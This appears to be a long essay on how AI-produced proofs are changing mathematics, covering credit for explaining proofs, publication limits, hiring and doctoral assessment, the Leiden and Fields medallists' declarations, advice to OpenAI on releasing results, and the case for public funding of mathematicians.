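Litt also describes three groups that found very similar proofs of a conjecture in probability almost simultaneously. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have likewise reproduced each other's results. He thinks the duplicate proofs add little to mathematics beyond showing that current models can solve the problem.

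In Litt's scenario for 2027, the best way to get ahead is to play "the slot machine for conjectures", which means asking an AI agent to choose some open problems, solve them and check the solutions, without having to read any of it. He says some people already produce several short papers a day this way. Talking about unfinished work also becomes dangerous, because models can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. Several colleagues had already told Litt that they no longer discuss work in progress for this reason. The evidence is only anecdotal, but some of the young mathematicians who answered the MIT survey in the autumn said the same.

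In 2028 autoformalisation becomes cheap, and people use it to find and repair many errors in the literature. But the formal proofs sometimes differ from the written ones, so mathematicians can trust a paper's statements more easily than its ideas. Much of this came early, when OpenAI's formal and written Navier–Stokes proofs differed in September and Axiom repaired the classification of finite simple groups in October.

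From 2029, AI also builds theories and poses conjectures, while people direct teams of agents much as scientists run a laboratory. Universities still reward papers. Litt asks who would engage with all this work and how anyone would train the next generation.

### Two careers

An invented example shows how the rules for credit affect a career. Ana asks AI systems to solve open problems, and in one year she publishes 24 theorems with machine-checked proofs, none of which she has studied. Ben spends the same year on one long machine proof that someone else obtained. He finds its main idea, shortens the proof to 15 pages and teaches it to others in his field.

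Suppose each result is worth 10 points, which universities can divide between whoever obtained the proof and whoever explained it. Suppose too that other mathematicians explain three of Ana's 24 theorems.

| Rule for each result | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 points for obtaining the proof | 240 | 0 |
| 2 for obtaining the proof and 8 for explaining it | 48 | 8 |
| The same, but no points until someone has explained it | 6 | 8 |
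| The same, and Ana has AI write all 24 explanations | 240 | 8 |

If only theorems count, Ben gets no credit for his year of work. Giving the explainer four times as much credit as the prover still leaves him behind Ana, because she can obtain proofs so quickly that even a little credit for each one adds up. Ben comes out ahead only if a proof that nobody has explained earns no credit.

The last row is the most worrying. Once AI can write an explanation that a committee can't distinguish from Ben's, points for written explanations fail for the same reason that points for theorems did. Universities would then have to judge Ana and Ben by what they understand, or by what other people have learned from them.

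### Credit for explaining

Timothy Gowers proposed something close to the table's second and third rules in his July post about the Leiden Declaration. If Person A gets a model to solve an important problem and Person B works through the solution and explains it to others, Gowers thinks B should get "the lion's share of the credit". Mathematicians now admire people for talent and speed, but B's credit would be more like the gratitude readers feel towards the author of a beautiful textbook.

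He doesn't think anyone needs to own the result. If theorems stopped belonging to mathematicians, he suggests, it might bother people no more than stars not being named after astronomers. He wouldn't credit the unit-distance disproof to any person. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) takes the opposite view, that credit and responsibility belong to people. Most publishers don't allow an AI tool to be an author because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper. OpenAI avoided the question by listing only itself as the author of the unit-distance paper. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI researcher argued that it would be wrong to single out the few people who had prompted the model and checked the proof.

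Changing how credit is given might also make mathematicians more willing to discuss unsolved problems. If solving a problem from someone else's seminar earned very little credit, listeners would have less reason to rush to give it to a model, and speakers would have less reason to keep quiet about it. The change wouldn't affect AI companies, which want publicity and customers rather than tenure.

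One difficulty, Goedecke notes, is that being the first to solve a famous problem is a much more compelling goal than finding a better way to explain the AI's solution, and it is easier to award prizes for. He still expects people to work on explanations, partly because it is easier to work out why something is true once you know that it is. He also thinks there may be separate leagues, as in chess, where the first human solution would earn acclaim even after a machine had solved the problem. But it would be hard to confirm that a solution was human, because a mathematician may work on a proof for months at home, while officials can watch chess players compete.

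Explanations are also harder to judge than theorems. A proof is either correct or not, but the mathematicians in Inglis and Aberdein's study couldn't agree on the qualities of a single short proof. Gowers is uneasy about "proper evaluation", because good mathematicians can differ about the significance of a result without either being clearly wrong. One could wait to see whether other people use an explanation, but that can take longer than a postdoc's contract.

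Citations would help only a little. Bachman notes that mathematicians normally cite the work they use directly, but not the older work behind it. If a machine proof cites Ben's article, the people whose ideas the article explains may get no credit.

In September Litt published a more hopeful essay, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). He argues that mathematicians are trying to produce and understand good mathematics, and to produce good mathematicians, and that theorems were an incomplete measure of this. Proving theorems can't have been the real goal, he argues, since a computer could apply the rules of deduction to the axioms forever and produce theorems that nobody wants.

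Litt also warns universities not to just reward whatever AI still does badly. Today that might be exposition, building theories and asking questions, but AI improves much faster than universities change their rules. This is a serious problem for Gowers's proposal, as Gowers half admits when he asks why AI shouldn't write the explanations too. The proposal can still work if universities credit Ben for the people who now understand the proof because of him, rather than for 15 well-written pages. Litt would rather protect activities than institutions, and he mentions learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door. Universities have never tried to turn those into points, perhaps because it is hard to do.

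### Journals and preprints

The most immediate changes have been at arXiv, where mathematicians post almost all their papers before publication. Its staff can now suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted AI output without checking it, according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist, or a note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the rule but doubted it could be enforced at scale. The rule also catches only careless people, since anyone can ask a model to check the references.

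In October arXiv also limited each person to two submissions a month. This stops people from posting several papers a day but still allows 24 a year, so Ana could carry on as before.

Gowers would not be sorry if a flood of AI papers brought down the journal system. He says journals now add little to a preprint except a bit of prestige. But he doesn't want a free-for-all, because he fears that mathematical traditions could die if nobody organises the material.

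Eduardo Sontag suggests two layers of publication. The lower one would be a large machine-readable record of proofs, conjectures, counterexamples and failed attempts. The upper one would contain mathematics written for people, including papers, lectures and books. Ana's theorems could go straight into the lower layer, where anyone's software could find them, without competing with Ben's article for space or attention. If universities rewarded only the upper layer, she would have little reason to pad her publication list.

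Etingof and Gerovitch want publications to include recorded talks, interactive companions and papers that act as virtual agents. They also propose a "big cleanup" of the existing literature, in which mathematicians would use AI to find errors, gaps, conflicting conventions and results that several people have discovered under different names. This would be very useful, but Bessis says nobody gets rewarded for this kind of work, so the cleanup depends on changing what universities pay for.

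### Hiring by conversation

If papers no longer show what people understand, hiring committees can find out by talking to candidates. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to hire on the basis of talks, interviews and long conversations, along with recommendation letters from people who know the candidate well. They would value a theorem proved with a lot of help from AI as highly as one proved without it, and they want committees to assess the mathematician rather than how the theorem was proved. However, Pal and Park note that some mathematicians oppose hiring colleagues who substitute AI output for their own work.

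Kontorovich argues that a difficult piece of mathematics takes three to five years of hard work to absorb, but that three to five minutes of a talk are enough to see that the speaker hasn't absorbed it. This is probably too confident, but good questions do reveal a lot. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that oral examiners ask for examples at the edge of a theorem's assumptions, or ask the student to find and repair the mistake in a failed argument.

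Suppose a student states that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, with both ends included, always reaches a largest value. The examiner asks what happens if the ends are left out. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* then gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it, because 1 is no longer in the interval. The examiner then offers a faulty proof, which takes points where the function gets closer and closer to its highest level and claims that those points must settle down somewhere. That claim fails for the function (*x* − ½)², which is highest at both ends, so the points could jump back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. The student can repair the proof by keeping only some of the points, chosen so that they do settle down. These questions are hard for a student who has only memorised the theorem, but often enjoyable for one who understands it.

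Judging mathematicians by how they talk introduces its own biases. Koberda worries that committees will reward the eloquence of native speakers, and that a few people will become the judges of a vague "taste". He admits he has no good remedy beyond clear standards and several evaluators. Kontorovich agrees that confidence, looks and social ease will matter, but he thinks competition will correct this, because departments that choose people for their accent will fall in the rankings. But rankings take years to change, and the correction would not help the people those departments had already turned down.

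Letters from people who know the candidate well also favour students whose supervisors are well connected. A mathematician without connections could overcome that disadvantage by proving a theorem. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, became famous within weeks of proving that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. If a proof is no longer strong evidence of its author's ability, the next outsider will need someone to invite them to speak before they can gain recognition.

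Conversations also take a lot of time. Giving each of 400 applicants half an hour with three professors would take 600 hours of the professors' time. So committees will keep choosing shortlists from documents, where a long list of papers still helps. A working group in theoretical computer science at the Simons Institute in Berkeley has proposed that committees look at no more than three works by each applicant and test technical depth with "chalk talks" given at a board. Ana could submit her three most impressive theorems, but the other 21 would no longer help her.

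### Why one department can't do it alone

Pal and Park built a mathematical model of hiring in which applicants either study deeply, which takes more effort, or use AI to produce papers they don't understand. The department sees only how many papers each applicant has and whether they passed an interview. Applicants who understand their field always pass, and the others fail with probability τ.

Let *W* be the value of the job to the applicant, δ the extra effort of studying deeply, measured in the same units, and τ the chance that the interview catches someone who took the shortcut. If the department hires everyone who has many papers and passes the interview, a talented applicant who studies deeply is sure of the job and gains *W* − δ. One who takes the shortcut gains (1 − τ)*W* on average, so deep study is worth it when τ*W* is at least δ. Suppose *W* = 1 and δ = 0.2. Deep study then gains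 0.8, while the shortcut gains 0.1 if the interview catches 90% of those who take it and 0.9 if it catches only 10%. In the second case, even talented people would take the shortcut. Applicants also have to know that the interview is accurate, because a strict test won't change how they study if they believe it is easy.

A better interview doesn't help if papers alone are enough to get someone hired. Departments then hire prolific applicants who fail the interview, so applicants have little reason to study deeply. This is the best argument for limits like arXiv's quota and the three-work rule, which make long lists of papers less valuable.

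Applicants and departments can also get stuck in this model. If every applicant has taken the shortcut, everyone who passes the interview was lucky, so departments stop trusting the interview and reject them all. Nobody gains by changing alone, because a single applicant who has studied deeply looks just like the lucky ones, and a single department that starts hiring people who pass will at first get only lucky ones. Pal and Park conclude that departments need to commit together, in advance, to rewarding understanding. This was difficult to achieve in their simulations of people copying whatever seems to work.

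Unlike the departments in this model, real ones have classes to teach, so they can't reject everyone for long. The model also assumes that people who use AI learn nothing, which Pal and Park acknowledge is a simplification and several of the learning trials contradict. But their conclusion about coordination doesn't depend much on either point. Students choose how to spend five years before they know which department will interview them, so one department's rules can't influence them much.

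Kontorovich argues that universities would still have reason to pay people who understand mathematics even if AI could explain it better, because most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people. He points to how much children disliked Zoom lessons during the pandemic and how disappointing online courses turned out to be. Koberda is less sure, because an AI system might one day be better company than most humans. The pandemic evidence is also more about screens than machines, since human teachers gave the Zoom lessons. Kontorovich may well be right about students, but nobody has tested this with a machine that explains research mathematics well.

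### Changing the doctorate

Kontorovich describes the usual American doctorate as two years of courses, reading and exams, two years of research, and nine months of writing up. Because the thesis nearly guaranteed that the student had done the work, the defence could be an easy talk about results the supervisor had already approved. He thinks the training doesn't need to change much, since hard mathematics still takes years to understand, but examiners have to change how they check that a student understands it. The mathematicians who met at Harvard in September to discuss doctoral education similarly recommended giving less weight to the text of the dissertation and more to the defence and other in-person assessments. For that to work, students have to be able to fail their defence, which rarely happens now.

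Etingof and Gerovitch would go further. They want students to specialise later, read more widely and spend more time explaining mathematics at the blackboard. They would also accept a thesis that proves nothing new if its ideas, questions, connections or synthesis are original. Students would then not have to find a problem that no model can solve. But a first proof gave them a clear standard to meet, and it is harder to judge when a synthesis is good enough. AI can also write a synthesis, so examiners would still have to question the student.

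Koberda and Kontorovich discuss dividing a student's work into two modes, one without AI and one with it. Kontorovich compares using AI to using a forklift, which is sensible for loading a truck but silly at the gym, where you want to get stronger. He believes that students can easily tell which of these they are doing. Koberda replies that this takes training, and the Turkish school trial supports him, since the pupils with an ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. Koberda suggests that students try to reconstruct an argument alone a few days after AI has helped them understand it.

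Etingof and Gerovitch also propose small research groups that use AI together. A professor and a few students with a shared background first discuss a problem while the students take notes. The professor then gives the notes to an AI system and asks for a response. The students each check part of the response, then discuss the whole. They write up the surviving ideas in a shared document, which they keep revising with comments from one another, the professor and the AI. The group judges itself by the mathematics it produces and by how much its members have learned.

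This would keep people talking to one another and make sure that somebody reads everything the machine writes. It would also let students propose ideas before they see the machine's, which should appeal to the young mathematicians who said they would rather leave than only explain AI proofs. But if the AI's response is nearly always better than the notes, students may stop putting much effort into writing them.

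## Who should choose and pay for mathematical research?

Universities can change how they hire and train mathematicians, but they can't decide which theorems an AI company tries to prove. For most of the last three centuries, mathematicians have chosen their own questions while someone else paid. States took over funding from private patrons such as the Medici family, who supported Galileo, as Boaz Barak recalls on Windows on Theory. A modern university pays a mathematician's salary but mostly lets other mathematicians judge the work. In 2026 companies began to choose some of the questions.

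### Problems that companies pick

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems and one version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The company gave no details until it released the papers on 6 October. For those 15 days, anyone working on an open problem had to decide whether to continue without knowing if the model had already solved it.

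OpenAI didn't have to choose its problems very carefully because it could try about 4,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Some of the people who pick problems are excellent mathematicians, such as Levent Alpöge at Anthropic, but their employers decide when to publish and who can use the models.

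Companies have two reasons to care about mathematics that have little to do with the subject itself. Solving a famous problem is good publicity, and programs can check formal proofs without human help, which gives companies almost unlimited feedback for training their models. They will therefore tend to favour famous or easily checked problems, which aren't always the ones people would learn most from.

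### Two declarations

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out on 2 June 2026, before AI had solved most of the famous problems. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others had met at Leiden University the previous September, and a working group of 16 spent eight months writing the text. It sets out five values of mathematical research and five threats to them:

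| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones |
| Results have authors who take credit and responsibility | AI systems draw on published work without citing it properly |
| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary equipment | Careers come to depend on tools that some people can't get or won't use |
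| Experts judge work by shared standards | Companies announce results in press releases before experts can assess them |
| Mathematicians choose their own direction | Problems that suit automation get priority over deeper ones |

The working group wants mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, take responsibility for the results and look for the earlier ideas behind them. It also asks them to consider working more slowly rather than using a faster tool from a company whose values they reject. It recommends that mathematical societies and charities insist on peer review and support research laboratories that don't depend on industry. It wants governments to regulate AI companies, strengthen authors' legal rights and pay for public computing.

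The group asks least of the companies, because mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. It mainly wants mathematicians and companies that work together to follow the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and companies to let employees speak openly about company policy. Michael Harris, a member of the group, complains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) that industry publicity gives people a distorted picture of what mathematics is for. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,487 names.

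Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) published a shorter declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He and 24 other Fields medallists had put it together in about a week. They say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. Companies now use the same problems to measure their models, and often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists fear that producing answers faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground".

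The medallists say that AI could speed up genuine understanding, and they don't ask companies to stop. Their text raises a concern with mathematicians, companies and society but doesn't tell any of them what to do, which may partly explain why nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, was "completely dissatisfied" with it. In a reply on Proofs and Prompts, he says nobody should have expected a corporation's goals to match those of mathematicians. He agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing it. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand changes in their own profession. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about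 the companies, but denies that mathematicians have taken good care of their own students and ideas. Both criticisms seem fair, though companies can still damage a profession that has been treating its own students badly.

### Why Gowers signed neither

Timothy Gowers has doubts about what the Leiden Declaration says on credit and journals, and he questions its demand that companies get consent before they train AI systems on mathematicians' work. He points out that anyone can already read most of that work on arXiv, and that mathematicians are usually delighted when another person learns from it. People who object to machines doing the same need a further reason, such as a fear of what a machine that reasons so well could do.

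He is also less worried than the working group about losing control of the subject. He thinks a company that produced a great deal of dull mathematics couldn't use its money to persuade mathematicians that the work was interesting. Usually, mathematicians say an AI system can do one thing but not another, and the company then takes up the challenge. This gives mathematicians some influence, but it is an odd kind of control because the company may next work on whatever they complain about.

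Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with the medallists that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, and had other reasons for not signing their declaration. He gives an example from when he was about 11 and tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 1, 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when a teacher later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

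He disagrees with their statement that solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding. He thinks mathematicians lie along a spectrum, from those who want understanding and solve problems to get it, to those who want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. He doesn't want to tell the second group, which includes him, that their temperament is wrong, and he worries that the community might become bitterly divided. If he is right about the spectrum, the claim that "mathematics is really about understanding" is partly a proposal for what the profession should become. A government that paid only for understanding would be asking some mathematicians to change their goals.

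András Juhász opposes the more drastic idea that mathematicians should keep certain problems away from AI. On Proofs and Prompts, he asks what people would think of cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI within weeks but preferred to run the experiments themselves because of how much they would learn. If a mathematical problem matters to the public, he argues, keeping AI away from it works against the public good. If it doesn't, people may wonder why they are paying anyone to study it.

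This is a strong argument against bans, but neither declaration asks for one. The comparison with medicine also fits results that people can use immediately, unlike most theorems. A problem, like a school exercise, can matter mainly for what people learn by working on it, and few people think teachers harm the public by keeping the answers from their pupils.

### Who gets to judge a proof?

Alexander Gamburd, who teaches at the City University of New York, connects the dispute with the Enlightenment in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Thinkers such as John Locke admired mathematics because its proofs don't depend on anyone's authority, so a peasant with enough patience could check one as well as a prince. Gamburd argues that, with few exceptions, mathematicians used to understand whatever they certified.

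He ranks proofs by how hard they are for a person to grasp, starting with those a person can take in whole. The computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem ranks higher, though people devised its strategy. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof ranks higher still. About 10,000 AI agents produced its 166 pages in 88 hours, along with 616,000 lines of Lean, and as far as he knew nobody had read it all, though a person presumably still could. He fears that the next proofs will be too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime. He expects them soon, because companies train their systems on results from a proof checker, which accepts unreadable proofs as readily as readable ones.

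Someone less sympathetic to professors could draw the opposite lesson from Locke. Before proof assistants, an outsider with a long proof had to persuade a specialist to read it. Anyone can now run a checker, and whether a proof passes doesn't depend on who wrote it. People who insist that a result counts only once human experts have accepted it are therefore also defending those experts' power over reputations, jobs and grants.

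The charge is mostly right about correctness, where experts who defer to a proof checker lose little besides status and some very tedious work. It is weaker on whether a theorem deserves attention, which Lean can't determine. Power that experts give up also doesn't automatically pass to the public, and so far companies have gained much of it.

### Advice to OpenAI

In September OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company with a large influence on mathematics but can't make decisions for any of them.

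In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) admits that companies may ignore the group or use it for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies publish results if they refused to suggest a better way. He also thought that turning OpenAI down would have let the company portray them as out of touch. Jerome Buzzi replied in a comment that companies could easily have hired academics to explain academic standards if they had been interested.

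More than 600 people answered the group's survey about how companies should release results. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. The group wants more from companies when nobody understands the result yet, and OpenAI's release a week later shows how far the company followed the advice:

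| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Continued, and called such testing important |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while looking for alternatives |
| Prompts, time, cost and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published estimates of computing and ten summaries of reasoning |
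| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for 42% of the results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on how many it had attempted |
| Money for understanding the results, which existing non-profit bodies would distribute | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI also said that it would improve citations and exposition in future releases. The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants the subject to stay centred on human understanding, called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, 2026). The group's advice probably made the release more informative, but it didn't change which problems OpenAI chose to solve.

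The request for money matters because working through a result can cost far more than producing it. Suppose each of the 372 problems takes 20 expert-weeks to digest, as in the invented example of the 40 specialists. The whole release would then need 7,440 expert-weeks, or about 155 years of one person's work. At $200,000 a year for salary and overheads, also an invented figure, that comes to $31 million. By comparison, OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each in computing. Unless companies pay for some of the digestion, universities will bear nearly all the cost of a release whose timing and contents they didn't choose.

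### Who can use the machines?

AGMAI also wants mathematicians to have fairer access to the best AI systems. Capucci (2026) welcomed the advice on Mastodon and took it to mean that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access than by solving problems themselves. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, says the aim is to prevent a hierarchy in world science.

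Companies already give some people free access to their AI models. Gowers has free use of OpenAI's Pro models and has been able to use some models a few days before their release, though the company has never paid him. In October 2025 Google announced that it would give money and access to its mathematical AI systems to five research institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study. Such schemes are useful, but the companies choose who benefits. The schemes could also make people more reluctant to criticise a company, even if nobody intends this.

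Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians. Buying each of them a $200-a-month AI subscription would cost only about $19 million a year, before any discount. But a subscription doesn't include the private models that companies test on open problems. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release its model but gave no date.

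A mathematician who types a half-finished proof into a company's chatbot has to trust the company to protect the proof and not exploit its access to it. In the German position paper *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) want rules that protect unpublished research by default and stop people from exploiting privileged access to it. They expect that blanket bans would only drive AI use into hiding or to other research communities.

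In September Dimitris Koukoulopoulos of the Université de Montréal proposed what he called a CERN for AI-assisted science. CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where member countries jointly pay for particle accelerators that would be hard for any of them to build alone. He wants governments to fund computing that would let academic researchers use AI as powerful as the AI companies' own. He cites Canada's promise of public computing and the "gigafactories", or large computing centres, that the European Union plans to build. In November Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, put the cost of seven of these at about €30 billion, though they would serve industry as well as science.

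Public computers would let mathematicians keep their ideas private and choose their own problems. But AI chips age within a few years, while physicists can use an accelerator for decades. Public computers would have to compete with companies that keep buying newer chips, whereas no company competes with CERN to find new particles. A government would also need to train a model, license one or use one that developers have released. A good public system that lags somewhat behind the companies is probably a more realistic goal than matching them. Most mathematicians would find it adequate for studying proofs, though it would rarely be the first to solve a famous problem.

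### Deciding what matters

On 4 December Braverman published his essay on Aaronson's blog because he thought mathematicians were talking about their future as if they were spectators. He wants them to ask what they would like to happen instead of what will happen. Mathematicians used to rely on famous problems to decide much of what counted as important. Now that proofs are easy to produce, he argues, they have to decide openly which questions are worth asking.

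Critics accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts whenever AI gets better at something, and Braverman answers that this is part of their job. If someone learned to make gold, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price the same day. An AI system can help people explore mathematics, but he says it can't decide what matters to them. He adds that a community can credibly judge value only if many of its members still do mathematics.

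Braverman is right that no proof can force people to find a theorem interesting, and mathematicians can act on his advice now through what they teach, publish and reward. But if machines made theorems easy to prove, mathematicians employed to prove them would lose their jobs. Braverman's argument shows that there would still be work in judging which theorems matter, but not that society needs 8,000 people to do it. When he writes about what "we" value, he means mathematicians, but most of the money comes from people who will never read a proof. Companies can also ignore what mathematicians value unless it affects the companies' publicity or sales.

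### What would the public be paying for?

Braverman notes that 8,000 mathematicians is only about twice the number of general and operations managers in the American paper wholesale trade. At an illustrative $200,000 each, the mathematicians would cost $1.6 billion a year, or less than $5 per American. Much of that money already pays for teaching. Even a small expense needs justification, and the economic benefits of new theorems are uncertain.

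Barak gives education as one of the main reasons to keep mathematicians. Education is the strongest reason to employ people who know mathematics well, since students need teachers no matter what machines can prove. It supports research less directly, because Fabian Waldinger's evidence that students do better with excellent researchers comes from doctoral students. Education alone would probably justify keeping strong research groups at the universities that train future lecturers, and fewer such groups elsewhere.

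A second reason is that people need to judge what AI systems and their owners tell them. Braverman calls mathematically trained people in industry, government and daily life a form of "defense in depth", and Barak thinks an educated society will matter more as AI becomes more powerful. The case for paying researchers to do this is very strong in cryptography, but most other fields need trained users of mathematics more than they need researchers. Independent experts will also need powerful machines of their own, or they will have trouble checking anything.

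Mathematicians can also serve as insurance in case AI systems turn out to be less reliable than people think, or their owners raise prices or withdraw them. Keeping all 8,000 for 20 years would cost $32 billion. Suppose that needing them again after losing them would cost the country $500 billion. Keeping them would then be worth the money if the chance of needing them within the 20 years were above 6.4%. If 2,000 were enough to keep the subject alive, the threshold would be 1.6%. Nobody knows the real figures, so this argument can't settle how many to keep, but it is a good reason never to let the number fall near zero. These mathematicians would also have to keep doing mathematics, because they would lose much of what they know if they stopped.

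Insurance and independent judgement are worth paying for only if people can still follow what machines discover. Barak thinks they can, because people have kept inventing abstractions that compress old knowledge. That is how undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics with brains much like those of cave dwellers, and he expects AI to invent such abstractions for its own discoveries. Gamburd's worry about training is the best reason to doubt this, since a proof checker rewards correctness but not clarity. Companies could reward clarity too, but telling clear proofs from ones that only look clear would be another job for trained mathematicians.

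The remaining reason is that mathematics is worth having for its own sake. Barak, who admits he is biased, says that number theory would be beautiful even if it had never been useful in cryptography. Many governments accept this kind of argument when they support orchestras, although recordings are nearly free. But most people can enjoy a concert without training, and very few can enjoy a proof in modern number theory. Juhász doubts that the general public would get more from a purely human solution than from an AI-assisted one, though he thinks people might value it as they value handmade goods. If culture were the only reason to fund mathematicians, they would have to compete with theatres and museums for money. They would probably spend much more time on public lectures, books and school visits, and there would be far fewer of them.
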